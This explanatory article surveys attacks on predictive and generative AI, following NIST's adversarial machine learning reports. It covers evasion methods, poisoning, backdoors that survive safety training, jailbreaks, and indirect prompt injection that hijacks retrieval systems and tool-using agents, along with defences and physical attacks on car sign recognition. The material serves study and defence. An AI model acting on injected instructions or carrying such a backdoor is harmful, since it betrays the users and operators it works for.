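# Attacks on predictive and generative AI in 2024: evasion, backdoors and prompt injection

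## Predictive and generative AI, and the ways each can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on AI systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. The core of such a system is a model, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure has fitted to examples. Because this behaviour is learned rather than written by hand, attackers have openings that ordinary software does not give them. They can add bad examples to the training data, alter the parameters, or find an input that the model handles wrongly.

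The most convenient overview of these attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that issues technical standards and voluntary guidance. One edition appeared in January 2024 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) and the next in March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

### Two kinds of model

Predictive AI assigns a label or a score to an input, as a spam filter does when it marks an email as spam or estimates the probability that it is. Most predictive models learn only a boundary between classes, such as spam and wanted mail. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or code, as a chatbot does when it drafts a letter. A generative model can also do predictive work, such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable. In 2025 Vassilev and colleagues still counted predictive systems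 as the majority of industrial applications, although chatbots get most of the publicity.

An attacker can act during a model's training, distribution or use. Someone who can add messages to a spam filter's training data can teach the filter to treat a certain phrase as harmless. Someone else can offer a doctored copy of the finished filter for download, and any spammer can reword a message until it gets through. NIST's scheme has only two stages, training and deployment, and covers distribution separately under supply-chain attacks. Distribution is worth treating as its own stage because so many developers now start from a downloaded model.

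Building a chatbot involves more parties than building a spam filter. One company trains a large language model on text from the web, a phase called pre-training. It then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of good answers, and often also trains it to favour the answers people prefer when they compare several. The model learns to refuse harmful requests in these later phases, and attackers can try to undo that training. A second company may fine-tune the model again and build it into a product. Apostol Vassilev, the NIST report's lead author, said in Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), "All models are vulnerable in all stages of their development, deployment, and use." His statement doesn't cover how often attackers exploit those vulnerabilities.

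### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

The 2025 classification sorts attacks by the kind of system and the stage, and also by what the attacker wants, knows and can control.

Attackers have four possible goals. An attack on availability delays or blocks other people's use of the system, for instance by feeding it inputs that take an enormous amount of computation. An attack on integrity makes the system produce the output the attacker wants instead of the correct one. An attack on privacy extracts confidential information, such as training records, the model's parameters, or documents the model can access. The fourth goal, misuse, applies only to generative AI and means getting around technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system. Misuse is a separate category because it does not fit the usual idea of a malfunction, since a chatbot that gives a user forbidden instructions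 may be serving that user well even though it harms others.

For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use or the source code of the learning algorithm, or may only have query access, which is the ability to send queries and read the answers. The sixth item, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. For generative AI they list four capabilities. Three are the same as before (control of training data, control of the model and query access), and the new one is resource control, the ability to alter a document or web page that the model will take in while it is running. Anyone who can publish a web page or send an email has some resource control.

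A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attack works only by sending inputs and observing outputs. Gray-box attacks assume something in between, such as knowledge of a model's architecture but not its parameters. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, and researchers use them mainly to measure the worst case. White-box attacks can still be a practical threat, because an attacker can develop one on a model whose parameters are public and then try it on a closed commercial model, where some of these attacks also work. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to defeat. NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box, but they should have a separate name, because an attacker may know exactly how a filter works without knowing any parameters of the model behind it.

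With these dimensions in hand, the main attacks are easy to define.

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that a trained model gives the wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example if a person would still interpret it correctly. In a January 2024 news release, NIST gave the example of markings on a stop sign that make a driverless car mistake it for a speed limit sign. Attackers can compute such changes or find them by trial and error.

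Poisoning means tampering with training data or model parameters so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. NIST co-author Alina Oprea said that a few dozen training samples, a tiny part of the whole set, are sometimes enough.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a pattern, a word or a condition. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or routine testing would reveal the behaviour. In the literature on predictive AI, backdoors based on poisoned data are the only attacks that require the attacker to act during both training and use, first to plant the trigger and later to present it.

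A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to do something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else.

| Attack | Kind of AI | Stage | What the attacker controls | Usual goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Predictive | Use | The input, or only queries | Integrity |
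| Poisoning | Both | Training or distribution | Training data or parameters | Availability or integrity |
| Backdoor | Both | Training or distribution, then use | Training data or parameters, and later the input | Integrity; in generative AI also misuse |
| Jailbreak | Generative | Use | Queries | Misuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | Generative | Use | Documents, emails or web pages | Availability, integrity or privacy |

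The rows overlap. For example, an attacker who poisons a chatbot's training data can plant a word that works as a jailbreak for any request.

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack achieves its stated goal. The two shares can differ widely. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who may try ten times on each test case will succeed in about 65% of the cases, although only 10% of attempts work. Success is harder to judge for generative AI, because a person or another model has to decide whether a chatbot's answer really contains what the attacker wanted, whereas a predictive model's wrong label for a road sign is plainly wrong.

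### Why a language model is open to injected instructions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software running the model picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the input side with a financial assistant. The company that runs it has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that tell the model to be helpful and concise. A user asks about a firm's cash flow. The application then searches a store of documents, finds some announcements of quarterly results and adds their text to the input, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation. If *s* stands for the system prompt, *u* for the user's request, *d* for the retrieved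 text and ‖ for joining end to end, what the model computes is

p(next token | *s* ‖ *u* ‖ *d*).

The order varies by application, but the input is always a single sequence, and nothing in the expression enforces a difference between *s* and *d*. Developers insert markers to show where the system prompt ends and other text begins. But the markers are also tokens, and they help only as far as training has led the model to give more weight to the text after one marker than to the text after another. If someone adds to one of the announcements a sentence asking the assistant to report a different figure, it reaches the model in the same form as the company's own instructions, and the model has some probability of acting on it.

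The NIST report compares this with SQL injection, a long-standing flaw in websites. A careless site pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and a visitor who types fragments of the command language can get the database to run them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Typical language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so this fix isn't available. Stripping every instruction out of the retrieved text wouldn't be enough either, because users sometimes have good reason to want data treated as instructions, such as when they ask an assistant to follow the steps in an attached memo.

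An ordinary spam filter scores an email by its words and doesn't follow instructions written in it, so it isn't vulnerable to prompt injection. A developer who replaces the filter with a language model introduces that vulnerability.

Prompt injection is more serious when the target is an agent, a language model connected to tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. The surrounding software passes the model's output to a tool, adds the result to its input and runs the model again. Each page the agent opens therefore becomes part of what the model reads, and a wrong output can send a file or run a program, while a chatbot could only give a bad answer.

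### Jailbreak or prompt injection?

The terminology for these attacks is not fully settled. In the January 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues used "direct prompt injection" for any text that a user enters to alter a language model's behaviour, and also called it a "jailbreak" when the purpose was abuse. Other writers use "prompt injection" only for instructions that come from a third party. The same term can therefore refer to a person manipulating their own chatbot or a stranger hijacking someone else's.

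The 2025 edition partly resolves this. It now uses "direct prompting attack" as the general term for attacks by the system's own user. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that aims to get round restrictions on the output. A direct prompt injection is one that exploits the way the user's text is appended to more trusted instructions, such as a system prompt. On these definitions, a user who tricks an assistant into revealing its system prompt has carried out a direct prompt injection but not necessarily a jailbreak. The edition does not use the new terms consistently. Its index still lists attacks by users as plain "prompt injection", and its pages on defences still use "direct prompt injection" for all direct prompting attacks.

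An easy way to tell a jailbreak from an indirect prompt injection is to ask who wrote the instruction. A user writes a jailbreak to defeat the model's safety training, whereas a third party plants an indirect prompt injection where the model will read it while working for someone else, who is often the victim. The wording can be identical, since attackers also use jailbreak techniques in injected text, but the remedies differ. A provider can close the account of a user who keeps trying jailbreaks, but closing the account of someone whose assistant read a malicious email does not stop the attacker.

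The fourth goal also changed its name, from "abuse" in January 2024 to "misuse" in 2025. Vassilev and colleagues defined abuse as repurposing a system's intended use for the attacker's own objectives. Their examples included hate speech and malicious code. NIST's news release that month described abuse attacks differently, as inserting incorrect information into a web page or document that an AI then absorbs, which sounds more like indirect prompt injection. "Misuse" is narrower and easier to test, because an observer can check whether a restriction failed without knowing what use the system's owner intended.

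### From the January 2024 edition to the March 2025 edition

None of the five attacks in the table was new in 2024. The January edition already covered all of them, along with malicious code hidden in model files and the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It described jailbreaks by role-play, by encoded text and by automated search. It covered indirect prompt injection in detail, but nearly every technique it described goes back to a single work by Greshake and colleagues, with demonstrations on products such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Agents had one entry in a list of common practices, next to plugins.

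In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues added jailbreaks that build up over several turns of conversation, injected text optimised by an algorithm, and single documents that can corrupt the answers of a retrieval system. They also added research on backdoors that survive later safety training. Among the attacker's capabilities for generative AI, they replaced control of the source code with control of the model. This allowed them to include an attack in which someone fine-tunes a model until it stops refusing. Evasion, which the earlier edition had listed for both kinds of AI, now appears under predictive AI only.

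By contrast, the section on model files that run code when someone loads them is gone, probably because the authors limit the scheme to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and a malicious file is closer to ordinary malware. But Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of slides from the same spring, still warned that several common file formats allow code to run this way.

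Comparing the two editions shows when topics entered the report more reliably than when the attacks occurred. For instance, the new pages on real-world evasion include attempts to fool identity checks in 2020. Agents are a clearer example of a topic that grew during the year. They now have their own section, and so do benchmarks, including AgentDojo, which tests whether data returned by a tool can hijack an agent. Even so, the new edition describes security research on agents as "still in its early stages".

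## How evasion attacks worked before 2024

Evasion is the oldest of these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and also Lowd and Meek, showed that adversarial examples exist for the linear classifiers then used in spam filters. A linear classifier gives each word a weight, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of wanted mail, and labels an email spam if the weights of its words add up to more than zero. A spammer who knows or guesses the weights can keep the sales pitch and add words with negative weights, such as a few lines about a meeting, until the total drops below zero and the filter lets the advertisement through.

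Deep neural networks pass an input through many layers of calculation and have no single weight for each feature, so it wasn't obvious that something similar would work on them. In 2013 two groups independently found a method that did. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", used it on deep networks that classify images. Biggio and colleagues used it on linear classifiers, support vector machines (an older kind of classifier that can draw curved boundaries between classes) and simpler neural networks, with one class treated as malicious and the other as benign.

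### The attacker's optimisation problem

Both groups used a calculation from training to attack the model. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the model gives a wrong answer. To choose the adjustments, training uses a gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. An attacker with white-box access can hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient for the input instead. This gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter.

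If *x* is the original input, *y* its correct label, δ the change and *L* the loss, the attacker's problem is:

maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, so the attacker looks for the change δ to the input *x* that maximises the model's loss *L* on the correct label, while keeping the size of the change, ‖δ‖, within a limit ε. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label *t* and minimises *L*(*x* + δ, *t*) under the same limit. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest δ that gives the label *t*. Biggio and colleagues pushed the malicious input as far as possible into the benign class, rather than just across the boundary.

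Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, and ℓ0 is the number of features that differ. All of these are rough substitutes for what a person would notice, and a change can be small by one of them and still be easy to see. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) point out in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, that there is no well-established mathematical framework for human-like perception of images.

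### The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

Szegedy and colleagues used a fairly slow general-purpose optimiser. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*))

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker runs the input through the model, computes the gradient, and keeps only the sign of each entry. They then add ε to each feature whose gradient is positive and subtract ε from each feature whose gradient is negative. If this would make a pixel brighter than white or darker than black, they clip it to the permitted range.

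The attack can discard the sizes of the gradients because the limit applies to each feature separately. The attacker gains nothing by changing a feature with a small gradient by less than the limit, so every feature should move by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

The weakness of the method is that the gradient describes the model only near *x*. A deep network's loss is curved, and a step that looked right at the start may overshoot or go the wrong way. Projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues developed, deals with this by taking many smaller steps:

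1. Start at *x*, or at a random point within the limit ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move each feature by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the permitted region. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means cutting back any feature that is now more than ε away from its original value.
4. Repeat from step 2, usually for a fixed number of rounds.

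Suppose that ε is 0.1, α is 0.03 and a pixel starts at 0.50. If the gradient's sign at that pixel stays positive, the pixel goes to 0.53, 0.56 and 0.59. The next step would take it to 0.62, so the projection cuts it back to 0.60. If the sign changes because other pixels have changed, the pixel reverses direction, which the single-step method doesn't allow.

### Why many small changes add up

A linear classifier shows most clearly why such small changes work. Suppose it has 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and gives an input a score of +0.8, where a positive score means "malicious". If the attacker changes one feature by 0.1, the score moves by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

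The attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every feature with a negative weight by 0.1. Each of the 1,000 changes lowers the score by 0.001, so the score falls by 1.0, from +0.8 to −0.2. The classifier now labels the input as benign, although no feature has changed by more than 0.1.

The attack works because all the changes push in the same direction. If the attacker chose at random whether to raise or lower each feature, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical movement would be 0.001 × √1000, or about 0.03, which is far too small for the attack to succeed. This is why a model can handle random noise well and still fail on an adversarial change of the same size.

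The number of features matters too. Changing each of *n* features of weight ±*w* by ε can move the score by up to *n* × *w* × ε, so with 100,000 features of weight ±0.01, a change of 0.001 to each can move it by 1.0. Even a small photograph has more than 100,000 colour values. Deep networks aren't linear, but for small changes to the input, the gradient can be used in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method does this, changing each input value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. On a linear model, projected gradient descent has no advantage over this method, because the gradient is the same everywhere.

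Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a single small change could make a network misclassify most of the images it was added to. The same change often worked on networks with other architectures, which suggests that networks trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes.

A computed change depends on every feature reaching the model exactly as the attacker set it, and a camera doesn't guarantee that. In an example from Hammel's slides on road-sign recognition, a model classified a doctored image file of a stop sign as a speed limit sign with 99.9% confidence, but classified a smartphone photo of the same image as a stop sign with 97.6% confidence. Attacks on physical objects therefore need larger changes that still work at different distances and angles and in different light. One technique, expectation over transformation, optimises the change over many simulated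 views at once. Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition, and Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs.

Evading security software is difficult because many changes are impossible. A malicious program must still work after the attacker alters it. Measurements of network traffic depend on one another, so changing only one can produce a combination that no real traffic could have. Pierazzi and colleagues developed a way to search only for changes that keep a program working, and used it to create Android malware that evades detection.

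### Attacks without access to the parameters

An attacker who can only send queries can't compute a gradient, but can estimate one if the model returns confidence scores. In the linear example, the attacker queries the original input and gets a score of 0.8. They raise one feature by 0.1, get 0.801, and conclude that its weight is +0.01. After 1,001 queries they know every weight and can carry out the white-box attack. Score-based attacks on deep networks use the same idea, known as zeroth-order optimisation. Testing every pixel separately would take too many queries, so attackers use shortcuts such as changing many pixels at once in random directions.

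Decision-based attacks need only the model's final label, which gives the attacker less information than the scores for all classes. The first such attack, the Boundary Attack, starts from an input that already has the label the attacker wants, such as a picture of a speed limit sign. The attacker moves it towards a picture of a stop sign in small random steps and queries the model after each one. If the label is still "speed limit", they keep the step; otherwise they discard it. The final picture looks like a stop sign to a person, but the model still classifies it as a speed limit sign. Later methods, such as HopSkipJumpAttack, use the labels of nearby points to estimate the best direction for each step. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

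A service can respond by detecting and rejecting long series of nearly identical queries. This stopped the best black-box attacks for a while, but *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concluded that such defenses were still insecure.

An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without querying the target model. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, computes adversarial examples on it with white-box methods, and sends them to the target. Papernot and colleagues trained the substitute on the target's answers to their queries. Others used several substitutes and did not query the target, reasoning that an input that fools several models will probably fool another. Demontis and colleagues found that success depends mainly on how vulnerable the target already is and how complex the substitute is.

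Researchers also trained a substitute for the email protection system of Proofpoint, a security company, and used what they learned from it to get past the real one. Fenaux and Kerschbaum concluded from their survey that transfer attacks may be easier than people had thought. An attacker who knows a lot about the target's training data or training process but nothing about its parameters can do almost as well as one who has them.

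### Three defences that lasted

Vassilev and colleagues single out adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the defences that have proved resilient.

In adversarial training, the developer runs an attack such as projected gradient descent against the current version of the model for each batch of examples, then trains the model to give the altered examples their correct labels. As the model improves, the attack has to find new weaknesses, and the model is trained on those as well. Stronger attacks during training produce a more robust model. Each step of the attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step attack increases the computation needed for training roughly elevenfold. The finished model is usually also less accurate on ordinary inputs, and there is no proof that a better attack won't defeat it.

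Randomised smoothing does give a proof. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy and takes the most common label. Moving the input a short distance can change the mix of labels only a little, so a label with a large majority is safe from small changes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability *p* of more than one half, no change with an ℓ2 norm below

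*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is about 0.32. The attack on the linear classifier changed 1,000 features by 0.1 each, which makes a total distance of about 3.2, so this guarantee would not cover it. More noise increases *R* but also makes the images harder to classify. Some inputs end up with no certificate at all, and the defender has to run the model many times for each one.

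Formal verification means trying to prove that no change within the limit alters the label. For the linear classifier, the absolute values of the weights add up to 10, so the lowest possible score is 0.8 − 10ε and the label is safe as long as ε is below 0.08. Deep networks are much harder to verify. Many are built from units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, and a network with 100 such units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Reluplex, an early verifier, searches these combinations efficiently enough to handle small networks. AI², another verifier, sends a range of possible inputs through the network at once. This is faster, but the ranges it computes are wider than the true ones, so it may fail to certify an input that is safe.

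Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider provable defences impractical for now, because they increase the computation needed to run a model by several orders of magnitude. Most researchers have therefore worked on defences without proofs.

### Why many other defences failed

Many of those defences worked only against attacks that already existed. A common mistake was to make the gradient useless without making the model more robust. Suppose the developer of the linear classifier rounds every feature to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before computing the score. A tiny change to a feature now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the fast gradient sign method no information. The defence looks perfect on a standard test, but changing every feature by 0.1 still moves its rounded value by 0.1, and the score still falls by 1.0.

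An adaptive attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get around it by keeping it when they run the model forwards but ignoring it when they compute the gradient. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation, comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The paper applied this and two related techniques to nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and circumvented seven of them.

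Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods that tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Tramèr and colleagues later broke 13 more defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence, although the developers had tried to test against such attacks themselves. Testing a defence against well-known attacks shows only whether those attacks fail, and even an adaptive test can miss a stronger attack that the tester didn't think of. Adversarial training has held up better partly because it makes the model harder to fool instead of hiding the gradient.

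### What attackers did

Researchers in this field usually consider a network robust if it correctly labels a certain percentage of altered test inputs. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) questioned whether that standard applies to real deployments and noted that attackers can use methods other than adversarial examples.

ID.me, a company whose identity checks several US state workforce agencies used, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool those checks in the second half of 2020. People trying to claim pandemic unemployment benefits wore masks, used deepfakes (realistic computer-generated images of a face), or presented pictures and videos of someone else. In 2022 US federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had used various wigs to get fake driver's licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

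Vassilev and colleagues class these cases as evasion, which is correct in the broad sense because the fraudsters changed what the camera saw to get a false match. But a convincing deepfake or a man in a wig might also fool a human clerk, in which case it isn't an adversarial example. The figure of 80,000 counts only the attempts that ID.me noticed, so it doesn't show how many others got through.

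In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry argue that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given adversarial machine learning a low priority. The team obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake web pages.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how one commercial detector of this kind works. The detector compares a page with the genuine sites of well-known brands. It passes pages that are identical to a genuine site, treats very similar ones as phishing because they are probably imitations, and treats those with little similarity as harmless. Pages in between go into a queue for human analysts. A phisher therefore wants a page that looks enough like the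 brand's site to fool a customer but not enough to trigger the detector.

From such a queue, Apruzzese and colleagues picked out 100 pages that seemed to have been altered to evade detection. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images, as spammers and phishers have done for decades, apparently without computing any of the changes. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the full count. The most common trick was changing the style of the company's name, on 25 pages. Blurry logos appeared on 23 pages, cropping on 20 and masking on only three. All the counts add up to 147, so some pages combined more than one trick.

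The size of the queue is less certain. Vassilev and colleagues give it as 4,600 samples, but in slides for a talk in February 2023 Apruzzese and colleagues put it at about 9,000 for July 2022 alone. According to the slides, the vast majority of those pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and the team examined only a small subset of the rest. So 100 out of 4,600, or about 2%, is not a reliable estimate of the share of uncertain pages that were adversarial. Two researchers also inferred the phishers' tricks from looking at the pages, and a blurry logo may just be a bad copy rather than a deliberate trick.

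Attackers have good reason to prefer simple methods, since someone who already knows which parts of a page a phishing detector is likely to check may not need an optimiser to evade it. In a 2021 contest to evade a black-box phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing pages. Researchers also developed automated attacks on such detectors, including the black-box optimiser in *Raze to the Ground* (2023), which alters a page's HTML code.

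Real systems are also harder to query than a model in a laboratory. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, whose first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. Few events reach the deep learning model at the end, and the system doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker can't easily tell which change affected the result.

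A phishing page altered to evade a detector must also persuade a person, a constraint that image researchers often ignore. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including computing experts, but most participants easily recognised others.

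None of this proves that attackers never use gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incident that involved gradients. On whether real attackers compute them, they wrote, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) still cited their work to support the statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past network intrusion detection.

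However, the phishing queue is a poor place to look for such an attacker, because it contains only pages the detector was unsure about. If a phisher computed a highly effective adversarial example, the detector would confidently label the page harmless, and the analysts would never see it.

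## Evasion in 2024: road signs, face checks, malware and phishing filters

Road signs are the usual example of evasion in the physical world, but until 2024 researchers had tried these attacks mostly on their own models. Of the six teams that had published working attacks with printed stickers or posters, only two had tried theirs on a commercial car. Those two each tested a single car model, which one team didn't name.

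### Three published attacks on four commercial cars

In September 2024, Wang, Xie and colleagues reported a much larger test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from best-selling US brands and tried three published hiding attacks on them. In a hiding attack, a printed pattern on a sign stops the car from detecting the sign. The three attacks were SIB, FTE and RP2, which is the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues.

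The team had no access to the internals of the cars' models, so it used transfer attacks, computing each pattern on two public object detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and then trying it on the cars. None of the original attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt them. Its versions of RP2 and FTE came within about three percentage points of the published success rates on the original models, and its version of SIB did better than the published one.

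Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, including one that recognised both, which made five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, there were 30 combinations. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunshine. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

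In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed on every run. The other two, both against the stop sign and tested on the same car, succeeded on every run. The "100%" in the paper's abstract refers only to these two. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer to other models. FTE had the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, and was reported to work on a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this study.

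An attack that works only half the time has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all three runs, so the two successes show that this car is vulnerable but not that the attacks are reliable. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure looks high because they tested only four cars but added up the sales of five brands to keep the makers anonymous, and a brand may not use the same system in all its models.

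### Spatial memorisation

Wang and colleagues found that one likely reason for the failures is that most of the cars remember a sign after it is out of view. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign at the right place. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these three cars kept it until they had passed the sign's location. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

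Spatial memorisation, which keeps a sign in the car's memory once it is detected, matters because researchers usually score an attack by the average share of video frames in which it works. Suppose a hiding attack always works in the near half of the car's approach and never in the far half. Its average is 50%, but it always fails against a car with spatial memorisation, which detects the sign in the far half and keeps it. An appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, always succeeds with the same 50% average, because one false detection is enough.

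To turn this into a metric, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the system to register a sign. If *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the attack's success rates in the separate stretches, then

hiding success = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₘ)

With five stretches and a success rate of 50% in each, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and appearing about 97%.

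The team then reprinted the three hiding attacks and measured them outdoors on the models they had been designed for, with full white-box knowledge. By the usual average, RP2 succeeded in 56.8% of frames, SIB in 87.1% and FTE in 47.5%. By the new metric, the figures were 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. FTE worked in 88.9% of frames within five metres of the sign but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres, and because the new metric is a product, one low rate like that sharply lowers the result.

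The formula treats the stretches as independent, which they probably aren't. A pattern that fools a model at 20 metres is more likely to fool it at 15, so the true success rate for hiding may be higher than the product suggests. The rate also depends on speed, because the number of stretches is *m* = *d*/(*vt*), where *d* is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, *v* is its speed and *t* is the time needed to register a sign. If *d* is 30 metres and *t* is one second, a car passes through about 13 stretches at 5 mph and about two at 30 mph. An attack that works 80% of the time in each stretch would succeed in roughly 5% of approaches at 5 mph and 64% at 30 mph. The team drove slowly for safety, but by their own metric this made hiding harder than it would be on an ordinary road.

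Memorisation can't be the whole explanation either, because the fourth car showed no sign of it and all six attacks on that car also failed. Patterns computed on one model often don't transfer to another.

If the metric is right, appearing attacks should do better on real cars, and a later result fits this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like graffiti or advertising but that a model detects as a road sign. They drove two commercial cars past the pictures ten times in each set-up, clearing the stored detections between runs. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "children crossing" sign in 97% of the runs. Only 21% of survey respondents saw a real sign in the pictures. However, the team checked only the dashboard display on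 the real cars and tested braking in a simulator.

### Attacks with light

*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes GhostStripe, a system that uses flickering light instead of a sticker, which stays on the sign where a driver or road inspector can see it. GhostStripe depends on the rolling shutter found in most car cameras, which exposes the rows of an image one after another. The camera in the experiments takes 30 microseconds to read each of its 1,088 rows, or about 33 milliseconds for the whole frame. If a lamp beside the sign changes colour several times during that frame, different rows record different colours and the picture shows stripes across the sign. People see an ordinary lamp because the flicker is too fast for the eye.

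Choosing stripes that fool the classifier is an optimisation problem like those in the previous section, but keeping them in place is harder. If the lamp's cycle doesn't match the camera's, the stripes drift up or down from frame to frame and the label keeps changing, which the car's software might notice. GhostStripe therefore matches the lamp to the camera's frame rate and tracks the approaching car with a laser rangefinder at the roadside. The attacker can then get the sign misread but can't choose which wrong label it gets, because they don't know when each frame begins. A second version gets that timing from a sensor clipped to the camera's power cable, which requires access to the car, perhaps through a dishonest garage.

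On a real road, at about 10 km/h in daylight, the first version made the classifier misread a stop sign in an average of 81.5% of frames when the attacker had the classifier's parameters, and in 73.4% when the attacker could only run a copy of it. The second version made the classifier output the attacker's chosen label, "priority road", in 83.2% and 82.4% of frames, respectively. The paper's headline figures of 94% and 97% come from the best runs.

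The tests used the camera from the reference design for Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, but the classifier was a small academic network trained on German road signs. So there is no evidence yet that GhostStripe works on a car that people can buy. Spatial memorisation, in which a system keeps its earlier detections, could also hinder the attack. Even under the second version, the classifier read the sign correctly in about 22% of frames when it first came into view, which might be enough for such a system. The stripes also blur when the camera uses a long exposure, and bright sunlight hides them. A carmaker could prevent the attack by using a camera that exposes all rows at once, though at extra cost.

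Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, replaced the lamp with a spinning blade of infrared LEDs in front of the sign. It draws a pattern that many cameras record but people can't see, and the attacker can switch it on remotely when a particular car approaches. The team reports high success rates against 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. The attack works only on cameras without an infrared filter, and only at dawn or at night, because the camera's exposure has to last at least one rotation of the blade. GhostStripe needs an exposure below about 1/500 of a second, so a camera setting that stops one attack may help the other.

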